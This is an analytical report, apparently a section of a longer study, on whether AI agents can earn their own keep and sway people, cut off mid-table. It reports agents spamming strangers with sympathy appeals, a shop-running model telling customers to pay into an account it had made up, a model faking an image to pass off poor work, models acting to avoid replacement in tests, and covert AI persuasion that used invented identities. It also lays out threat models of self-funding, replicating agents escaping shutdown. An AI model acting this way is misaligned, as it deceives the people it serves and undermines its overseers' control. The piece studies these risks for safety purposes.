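Kudzu, an agent running on a laptop, earned nothing, although its creator told it to earn money and spent $147.17 on computing. This account comes from the agent's own email and blog post, which Koebler (2026) describes in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*. Kudzu attributed its failure to free, better-known software that already did everything it offered. It denied that the quality of its work was to blame, but it was not a neutral judge of that, and Koebler found that its email made no sense.

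### iLands and the cost of running an agent

iLands, a platform from the company PawLogic, applies the same test to tens of thousands of agents. Users create the agents, which can then post, send emails and sell services. Nearly everything an agent does uses up credits. (iLands calls these tokens, but they aren't the fragments of text that AI companies charge for.) According to PawLogic's *iLands launches*, a press release, an agent keeps its earnings and absorbs its losses.

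Founder Kaixin Tang gave the main figures in an X post that Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reproduced in September. A thousand credits are worth about $1 of computing. A new agent gets 3,000 to 10,000 credits, and the average agent spends about 230 a day, or $0.23. When the balance reaches zero, the agent enters "Deep Rest" and does nothing until it gets more credits.

The average probably includes many agents that do very little. For *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) paid an agent called Sarah Kelly for an article about its own running costs. According to the agent, a short reply costs about 10 credits, an image 50 to 150, and ten seconds of video up to 1,000. A full day of work costs from a few hundred credits to a few thousand. The table compares Tang's average with a busy agent that spends 3,000 credits a day.

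| Money | Credits | Lasts at 230 a day | Lasts at 3,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest starting balance | 3,000 | 13 days | 1 day |
| Bronsdon's payment, $8 | 8,000 | 35 days | 2.7 days |
| Largest starting balance | 10,000 | 43 days | 3.3 days |
| A $25 commission | 25,000 | 109 days | 8.3 days |

A $25 commission could keep an agent that does little running for over three months, but an agent that actively looks for customers may need one every week or so.

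An agent can also meet the break-even condition and still run out of money, because the condition is about averages. For example, an agent might spend $0.23 a day and have a 1 per cent chance each day of a $25 sale. Its expected revenue is $0.25 a day, which is more than it spends. But if it starts with 3,000 credits, it has only about a 12 per cent chance of making a sale in the 13 days before they run out. On iLands the owner can revive it later, but an agent that rented its own server would need larger reserves.

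When Tang wrote the post, only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in Deep Rest. Many of the others were presumably new and still had some of their starting balance, so they weren't necessarily earning as much as they spent. Tang also wrote that the company was covering a lot of the real cost, so the computing may cost considerably more than the $0.23 a day an agent has to pay on the platform.

### What it would take to fund every agent

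By 23 October 2026 the number of active agents had nearly tripled, to 77,508, according to iLands. Of all agents on the platform, 5,210 had used X at least once, for example to post or update a profile. If all of these are still active, they make up about 7 per cent of active agents. Most iLands agents are therefore not AI-run accounts on an ordinary social network.

At Tang's average, the whole population would need

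77,508 × $0.23 ≈ $17,800 a day

or about $6.5 million a year. That is 713 commissions of $25 every day. The estimate is rough, because the active agents include some in a low-power mode, and average spending may have changed since Tang's post. If PawLogic were paying half the real cost, the population would need twice as much.

Sales between agents wouldn't help, since they only move credits from one balance to another. The money has to come from outside sources other than the agents' owners and PawLogic, whose money would be another subsidy.

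The sales that iLands advertises are tiny by comparison. One agent sold a fantasy game adventure for $20, and two others earned $25 each, one for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel and one for a bass line. A singer character licensed a two-song series for $100, and an agent that looks for broken websites got a $105 contract to make a business easier to find locally. These five sales total $275, enough to cover the cost of running the whole population of agents for about 22 minutes.

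There have been other sales, including Bronsdon's, but a company would presumably put some of its best examples on its home page. iLands publishes a count of its agents but not their total outside income, how many have earned anything, or how much of their computing PawLogic pays for. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether even 1 per cent of the agents cover their costs.

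Some buyers were also paying for more than the product. The game adventure was priced at $13, so its buyer's payment included a $7 tip. Bronsdon had seen iLands agents mentioned but had never dealt with one. He got in touch out of curiosity after the philosopher Henry Shevlin posted about an email from an agent called Pip. Shevlin's post got 1.19 million views. iLands reports that Pip's email led to a paid commission, and that Zack Addy became the first of its agents verified to have earned dollars after the philosopher Toby Ord shared a letter from the agent. As with Truth Terminal, much of the attention came through a person with an audience.

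Attention also costs an agent money. Bronsdon wrote to Pip after Shevlin's post, got no answer, and suspected that other people's messages had used up Pip's credits. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because answering 300 people at 10 credits each would use up a 3,000-credit balance.

### Why the agents send so many emails

By September 2026, many people were getting unsolicited offers from iLands agents. Ernie Smith, the freelance writer behind Tedium, received more than a dozen in three days, mostly offering to do research for around $25. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who writes about AI consciousness, counted roughly 40 in a week. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists services including fact-checking an article for $20 and describing what exposed surveillance cameras showed. One agent offered a story about how almost nobody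 was buying what agents were selling.

The prices on iLands make this behaviour unsurprising. If an email costs about as much as a short reply, one cent, a $25 commission pays for 2,500 emails. Even if finding and writing to a suitable person costs ten cents, one commission for every 250 people contacted covers the cost. The other 249 each lose a little time, but that costs the agent nothing. Ordinary spam has the same economics, but a language model can also mention each recipient's work, as nearly all of Sebo's emails did.

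Several agents asked for sympathy as well as work. One, called Yun, whose profile picture seemed to show a child, wrote that looking for work was "a survival mechanic for me" and that its service had received no orders in 26 days. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, compares the effect to Dickens. An agent that runs out of credits can be revived, so the appeals exaggerated the danger. They may still work on some people, particularly those who think AI systems might have feelings.

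Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". iLands added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed. Tang said the company was also considering limits on how often agents could write and checks to stop several agents contacting the same person.

PawLogic made the agents' activity depend on credits and gave them a way to email strangers, so it didn't need to order the campaign, and Tang may be right that nobody did. Owners can influence an agent too. An agent called Valdris asked the games site Rascal to announce a five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure, priced at 2,500 credits, or $2.50. Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, thinks the agent's owner probably told it to create and market the adventure. If so, the model wrote the adventure and the pitch to meet its owner's goal,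 under pressure from the company to sell.

### A charity drive and an office shop

Two older experiments are better documented. In AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, several AI models each have a computer and share a group chat that the public can watch. Their first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000 in a month, mostly for Helen Keller International. The models set up a fundraising page themselves and publicised it from an X account, but viewers could send them advice. Some donors may also have given because they enjoyed the experiment.

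The agents raised nearly $2,000 for charity, more than seven times the total of the five sales on the iLands home page. The charities got the money and Sage paid for the computing, so it was not revenue in Qu and colleagues' sense. Donors also did not have to trust the agents, because they could trust an established charity to spend the money well. An agent that asks for money to keep itself running cannot rely on a charity's reputation in this way.

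In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month to test whether an agent could manage a business. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. For a while it also told people to pay into an account it had made up.

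Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its AI-run shop had mostly stopped making weekly losses with newer models and better tools. It attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop had an easier market than most because its customers were in the same building, many were curious about it, and it didn't have to persuade anyone that it was real. The agents also relied on people for physical work, so a fair calculation of profit would include those people's wages.

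### Advertising and payments to creators

An account can earn money without finding individual customers if a platform pays it for its audience. The platform sells advertisements and gives creators who qualify a share of the money or a payment based on views and reactions. Posts that win attention can then earn income directly, without anyone deciding that an AI-written story is worth $25 or even knowing that an AI wrote it.

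In August 2026 a content creator in Mississippi claimed to be earning more than $10,000 a month by using AI to help write fictional Facebook posts meant to spark outrage (Michelle, 2026, *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month*). At an invented rate of $1 per 1,000 views, $10,000 a month would take ten million views. Doublespeed's clients reportedly averaged about 313,000 views per account in just under four weeks, so reaching ten million at that average would take about 32 accounts. The creator's income is possible, especially for someone with a few very successful posts, but the figure is self-reported.

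One good month of earnings proves little about a typical month, and creators who earn nothing from AI posts don't get articles written about them. Payment records covering several months would be much better evidence, along with the creator's costs and a list of any other accounts they had tried. Evidence about synthetic influencers on Instagram is similarly limited, because follower counts don't show what advertisers paid or how much of it went to the staff who plan the posts.

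Qu and colleagues cite a smaller case, in which Luis Benavides reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or about 10 cents per post. They also mention a model that its maker says costs about a dollar an hour to run under certain configurations. Running one copy nonstop for a week would cost about $168, so the agent could have made a profit of about $32 if it had used such a model and had no other expenses. But Benavides's figure is also a personal claim, and one week doesn't show what happens once search engines or the platform notice 2,000 similar posts.

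These cases are the most promising for meeting the break-even condition, because writing costs very little and the audience can be large. But they are poor examples of independence, because the Mississippi creator used AI as a tool and could stop at any time, and an agent that wrote all the posts itself would still be working for whoever received the payments.

### Freelance work and the Remote Labor Index

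A more capable agent could sell work that people already pay freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* measures how well agents do this work, using 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. People took over 6,000 hours to complete the projects, which were worth more than $140,000 in total, or about $580 each.

An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare that work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that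 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, about double the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A much-cited argument against self-funding agents, that they fail at 97.5 per cent of freelance work, is out of date. The index can also give a rough idea of whether this work would pay. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Dividing the cap by the success rate gives the most an agent would spend per acceptable project, including what it spends on failed ones.

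| Model | Success rate | Spending cap per project | Maximum cost per acceptable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $360 |

With projects worth about $580 on average, the first three models would lose money if they spent up to the cap every time. Fable 5.2 would make about $220 per acceptable project. Fable 5 had almost twice the success rate of Opus 4.8, but its higher prices would have made it less profitable.

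These cost estimates are pessimistic because most projects didn't reach the cap. The revenue estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agent finds clients for free, that the projects it succeeds at are worth as much as the others, and that clients keep sending work to a freelancer whose work is unacceptable more than half the time. It also assumes that prices stay the same as when people did the work.

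A freelancer should ideally refuse jobs that are too hard, or at least not deliver bad work, but agents have trouble with this. The Center for AI Safety found that they tend to overrate their own output, and got better results by adding a second agent to criticise the first. It also built an automated judge, which rated GPT-5.5 as successful on 17.9 per cent of projects, nearly three times the rate given by human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who discovered this would probably not hire the agent again.

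In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) make a different objection, that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while many jobs are not. They still expect better scores on the index to go with real usefulness. Epoch AI's own experience supports the objection. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

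### Why buyers are scarce

When agents could complete only one freelance project in forty, lack of skill was enough to explain why they earned so little. It still limits some agents. Codega found Valdris's adventure badly confused, because it included mushrooms it never described and left out the statistics a game master needs to run the monsters. But iLands agents still have few customers, even though the best models can now do a good deal of paid work and many of the agents offer tasks much easier than designing a building, such as writing a short researched article.

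The main reason seems to be a lack of demand. Tangermann pointed out that an editor who wanted an AI-written article could get one from ChatGPT for free. A better model doesn't solve this, because the customer can use it too. In *The Economy Has Spoken*, Tangermann (2026) describes a similar problem at CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, where sellers have uploaded many AI-generated items that hardly anyone buys.

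An agent can still have customers. Many people pay for things they could do themselves, and a client may prefer to hand off a difficult project that needs $150 of computing, specialist software and several rounds of checking. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent only needs to be profitable in a narrow field, or for some of the time. That seems right, but the agent has to offer something in that field that the customer's own AI doesn't. An audience is one example, which may be why advertising looks more promising than selling articles.

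Agents also struggle to earn people's trust. Rascal turned Valdris away because of its policy against AI work, and Yun didn't approach one outlet for the same reason. The agents have made this worse for one another, since a person who has had 40 begging emails is unlikely to read another carefully. Many iLands agents disclose that they are AI, which attracts a few curious buyers and puts off others. Operators who hide that they use AI, like those behind many synthetic influencers, avoid these refusals until somebody finds out.

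Receiving payment is easy if a person or company helps. Sarah Kelly sent Bronsdon an ordinary card-payment link, and a Facebook creator can give the platform a bank account. An agent on its own has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account (a later section covers identity checks). It could accept cryptocurrency, and Qu and colleagues list services that would take that cryptocurrency as payment for model use and computing. But a small business that wants more local customers, or an editor with $25 for an article, is more likely to have a credit card than a crypto wallet.

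## Changing what people believe and do

An agent that sells an article to a stranger has influenced what that person does. People also use "influence" to mean changing someone's mind, or just having a large audience. An agent can have one of these effects without the others. Truth Terminal, for example, could move token prices without changing anyone's beliefs. Each effect needs its own evidence.

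| Effect | Good evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Being seen | Platform records of views by real people | Follower counts, upvotes |
| Changing a belief | Opinions measured before and after, compared with a randomly chosen control group | Likes, comments that express agreement |
| Getting someone to act | Signatures, payments or votes, compared with a control group | Stated intentions |

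The control group matters because opinions drift, and because some people would have signed or donated anyway.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known attempt to change the minds of people who didn't know they were arguing with AI took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

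From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the forum without telling anyone. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three methods. Software selected new posts and randomly assigned one method to each. In the first, models such as GPT-4o saw only the post. In the second, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts then posted that reply at least ten minutes after the original post. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content, so these were approved-post accounts.

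The personalised comments earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, the generic ones 17 per cent and the fine-tuned model's 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments. The accounts also collected over 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, and the researchers report that no user suspected that AI had written the comments.

These rates probably overstate how persuasive the AI was. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. They also compared the best of 16 AI drafts with unselected human comments. The Decoder reports totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7 per cent. That is still nearly three times the human rate, though the two figures weren't calculated in the same way. More impressively, the researchers found that the personalised comments did better than 98 per cent of the forum's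 most experienced persuaders.

A delta doesn't prove that someone has a new belief, either. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that people award deltas for full reversals, partial changes and sometimes just a good point. Everyone who posts on the forum has asked for counterarguments. The researchers also didn't report whether anyone still held the new view a month later. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* adds that the study didn't control for other bots, trolls or the forum's reward system.

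It is also hard to tell how much of the persuasion came from the arguments, because the accounts misrepresented who was making them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 archived comments and found that 43 per cent claimed some identity for the writer. A person who changes their mind after reading about a stranger's invented trauma may have been persuaded mainly by the trauma rather than the argument.

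None of the people whose views the researchers tried to change had consented. The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, but argued the subject was important enough to justify it. The university at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported that the researchers had decided not to publish. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university's ethics committee had made recommendations that the team didn't follow, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*.

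### What one conversation can do

Experiments with consenting participants are less realistic, but they measure belief much better. Typically, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. A control group chats about something harmless.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27 per cent. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the argument to the person, which fits the tiny difference in persuasiveness between personalised and generic comments in the Zurich experiment. The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

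Voters' preferences between presidential candidates are harder to shift. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a late summer 2024 experiment in which over 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. People who talked to a bot supporting the candidate they opposed moved about two to four points towards that candidate, and a weaker effect remained a month later. Nature Asia notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

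*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group.

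| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers, chosen by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were bad at spotting false claims.

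An AI-run account that pretends to be a person has to give up much of this advantage on most social networks, where answering every reply instantly with 300 words would reveal that it is an AI. It can keep more of the advantage on a forum where long comments are normal. The Zurich comments, for example, had a median length of 226 words.

Most of the effect also wears off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. To produce lasting changes, an account would probably have to keep talking to the same people. An agent on a heartbeat can do that cheaply, as long as those people keep reading.

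Not every study finds that AI has an advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a 30-to-60-second campaign video was as persuasive as a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model is old now, but a campaign can already buy a short video and show it to people who would never agree to a conversation.

### From belief to action

In the last of the experiments with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

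*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Conversations with AI, which averaged seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

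The strategies that changed the most opinions were different from those that got the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign, at 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

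This matters for an account with followers, many of whom presumably agree with it already. The account may be able to get them to sign a petition, donate or turn up somewhere without changing their beliefs. But signing a petition is easy, and these results don't show that an AI could get people to do something expensive or dangerous. The participants were also paid to have the conversation.

### Simulated propaganda campaigns

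A campaign by many accounts that support one another is different from a single conversation. Secretly running a propaganda campaign to study its effects would be unethical, so researchers have simulated such campaigns.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulation of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3. Ten were campaigners who had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed it. In the first version, campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they proposed strategies every five rounds, and another agent combined these into a plan. The researchers ran each version three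 times.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The campaigning AI agents coordinated about as closely when they knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. They copied posts that had done well and re-shared one another's. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), a University of Southern California article, reports that the candidate was fictitious and that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results.

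The researchers stress that this coordination emerged without explicit guidelines. But their appendix says the second version's prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination" and the teammates' names. If so, part of the increase could come from the agents following those instructions. Even before the agents knew who their teammates were, 82 per cent of their re-shares went to them, probably because those were the accounts promoting the same hashtag.

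Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, ran a larger simulation with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones spreading misinformation. Malicious groups without a leader did more damage than those that took orders from one. Adding a single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, while adding more than ten increased it, although each additional agent had a smaller effect as the group grew.

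These simulations are fairly good evidence of how campaigners would behave, because a real operator could use the same models with the same prompts, and the models would probably re-share one another's posts in much the same way. They are poor evidence of how an audience would respond, because the simulated audience is also made of language models. An agent playing a voter considers the posts it receives and picks an action, whereas a person might scroll past them, mute the account or be at work. In the first simulation, one in five accounts belonged to the campaign, and the others lost nothing by using its hashtag. Orlando and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent that used the hashtag didn't necessarily support the candidate.

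To learn about people from a simulation, researchers would have to check its predictions against a real campaign whose effects are known. Orlando and colleagues plan to use data from real campaigns in later work. Until then, a result like 1.19 re-shares per post cannot be used to estimate how many voters a similar campaign would reach.

### The argument about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argues that such campaigns could do serious harm outside a simulation. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities, coordinate towards a goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little supervision and can work across several platforms.

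The argument that swarms of AI agents can influence people relies on three mechanisms. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, so thousands of accounts that look independent can create an apparent consensus. A swarm can also test many versions of a message and spread the one that gets the best response among its accounts, much faster than a human team could. And since the agents can keep running after an election, they can stay in a community for years and gradually change how it talks about a subject.

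The paper presents these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. It also cites the best historical evidence against its argument. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter around the 2016 US election, but 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that the operation relied on human labour, which limited how much it could post and test, and that it may also have aimed to create distrust.

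Most people never saw the Russian operation's posts, and cheaper labour doesn't obviously solve that problem. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that reaching people is hard. The researchers built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. This continued for eight weeks. Another group used a normal chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

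| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (could be zero) | 21 percentage points |

The chatbot had few opportunities for hidden persuasion. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the participants never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added features to encourage economic discussion. Rarity does not fully explain the small effect, because even among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a full discussion. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

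If one open conversation shifts support by 21 points, a campaign would need to talk to about one voter in 21 to move a whole electorate by one point. In an electorate of a million, that is roughly 48,000 people. At 14 minutes each, the median in the debating experiments, the conversations would take about 11,000 hours, which is a lot of work for canvassers but very little for AI. The AI would still have to find 48,000 people willing to talk about the subject for 14 minutes, and most of the effect may be gone within a year.

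The experiment doesn't refute the argument about swarms, because it tested one chatbot in private conversations. A public account can bring up politics at any time, and bystanders can read its arguments. The participants also didn't see hundreds of accounts agreeing with one another. Apparent agreement misled the OpenClaw agents most in the private copy of Moltbook, but nobody has run a comparable test on people over months. Adaptation seems the most plausible of the three mechanisms, since commercial operators already publish many versions of a video to see what works. The claim that a swarm could use persistence to change a community's culture has the least evidence.

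Some actors can also reach a large audience more easily than others. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Grok already had a huge audience, but people noticed almost immediately, which suggests that an account with that much reach would struggle to spread crude propaganda undetected.

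### Operations that AI companies have disclosed

Real operations give some idea of how well such accounts do outside experiments. In April 2025, Anthropic described one of the clearest examples, in which a commercial operator used Claude to run about 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for several political clients. Claude wrote comments and decided, based on aims the operator and its clients had chosen, whether a persona should like, share, answer or ignore a particular post. A social media manager would normally make these decisions.

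According to Anthropic, the personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The number of accounts measures the operation's activity rather than its success, because a bot can like a post without the author noticing. Anthropic did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, covered five campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. The people running them mostly used OpenAI's models to write and translate text, and made the decisions themselves. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, meaning the campaigns had barely reached real audiences. Jaidka and Ahmed note that such reports describe fake personas and comments even in campaigns that failed to gain traction.

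This record supports the view that automation alone doesn't win an audience, but the sample is biased. An AI company can report only the operations it detects among its own customers, so someone running an open model on private hardware wouldn't appear in these reports. Well-run operations are also harder to detect. The disclosed cases are from 2024 and 2025, when models were much weaker.

### Influence through attachment

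All these campaigns had an operator with a political or commercial goal. People can also act on behalf of an AI because they have grown fond of it, without anyone planning a campaign.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested on Reddit and X, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some missed GPT-4o's writing style or had built their work around it, and others described losing a friend or partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite more protests, saying only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

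The protests and OpenAI's reversal are well documented. The model's behaviour clearly contributed to the attachment, since many users said they missed it. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. Jaidka and Ahmed cite research finding that AI models affirm users' actions far more often than people do, and that this makes users more convinced they are right. A model that behaves this way could win defenders without any plan to do so, because its developers trained it on responses that people liked.

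There is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised the campaign. Some users probably asked it to help write their posts, and it may have encouraged them, but it would have done the same for many other causes. Customers also complain when companies withdraw ordinary products, which can't encourage them to do so. Finding out whether GPT-4o or its users first suggested campaigning would require their conversations from before the protests.

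The model plays a more direct role in the reports of spreading personas. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 LessWrong essay by Adele Lopez, collects public posts by people whose chatbots had taken on a mystical personality, often one that talked about spirals and awakening. Many of the cases involved GPT-4o. The users posted manifestos written by their chatbots, argued for AI rights, and shared prompts meant to bring out a similar personality in other people's chatbots. Anyone who used one of these prompts and posted the result could spread the personality further.

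The posts exist, and models probably wrote much of the text, judging by its style. The claim that the personas were trying to spread is an inference. A model that has been talking about awakening for hours will produce a manifesto when asked for one, and a user who enjoys the conversation has their own reasons to share it. Lopez also found the cases by looking for them, so they don't show how common the behaviour was or how many readers tried a prompt.

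These approved-post accounts are unusual because the person who copies each post from the chat window may believe that the AI chose the goal. True or not, that belief can make someone willing to post for the AI every day without pay.

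## From followers and funds to catastrophe: the threat models tested

A catastrophe takes more than an AI agent gaining devoted helpers, a large audience and a lot of money. The catastrophe researchers usually have in mind is loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which one or more AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People could also cause a catastrophe with AI systems that obey them, for example by using them to seize political power.

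AI-run accounts, or similar agents, might contribute to a catastrophe in four ways. Each is a chain of steps, and the table gives the best evidence so far for each step. "With human help" means that a person did something essential, such as opening an account or paying for a server.

| Threat model | Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that funds itself and spreads | Works for days without instructions | Has happened |
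| | Holds and spends money | With human help |
| | Covers all its own costs for long | With human help, including subsidies |
| | Copies itself onto new servers | Parts of the task, in tests only |
| | Starts copies faster than people remove them | Not seen |
| | Does catastrophic damage | Not seen |
| People with fleets of agents | One operator runs hundreds of accounts | With human help |
| | The accounts plan and adapt together | In simulations only |
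| | They reach a large audience | With human help |
| | The operator gains lasting power | Not seen |
| A misaligned model with supporters | People grow attached to a model | Has happened |
| | They protest when its developer withdraws it, and the developer gives way | Has happened, temporarily |
| | The model acts to avoid replacement | In tests only |
| | The model recruits people to protect it | Not seen |
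| | Supporters prevent its correction for good | Not seen |
| Many ordinary agents | AI content takes attention from people's work | With human help |
| | AI takes over most paid work | Not seen |
| | Governments and companies stop depending on people | Not seen |
| | People can no longer reverse the change | Not seen |

In the second chain, a human operator is part of the threat, so human involvement is not reassuring. All four chains have evidence for their early steps and none for their last ones. This pattern fits both a danger in its early stages and one that never arrives, so the middle steps deserve the most attention.

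### An agent that nobody can switch off

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without needing people to take part. They describe four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a sponsor supplies | Stop the program or revoke its logins |
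| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn at least what it costs to run | Shut down its server or account, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies on new servers and give them its keys, memory and instructions | Remove copies faster than they start |
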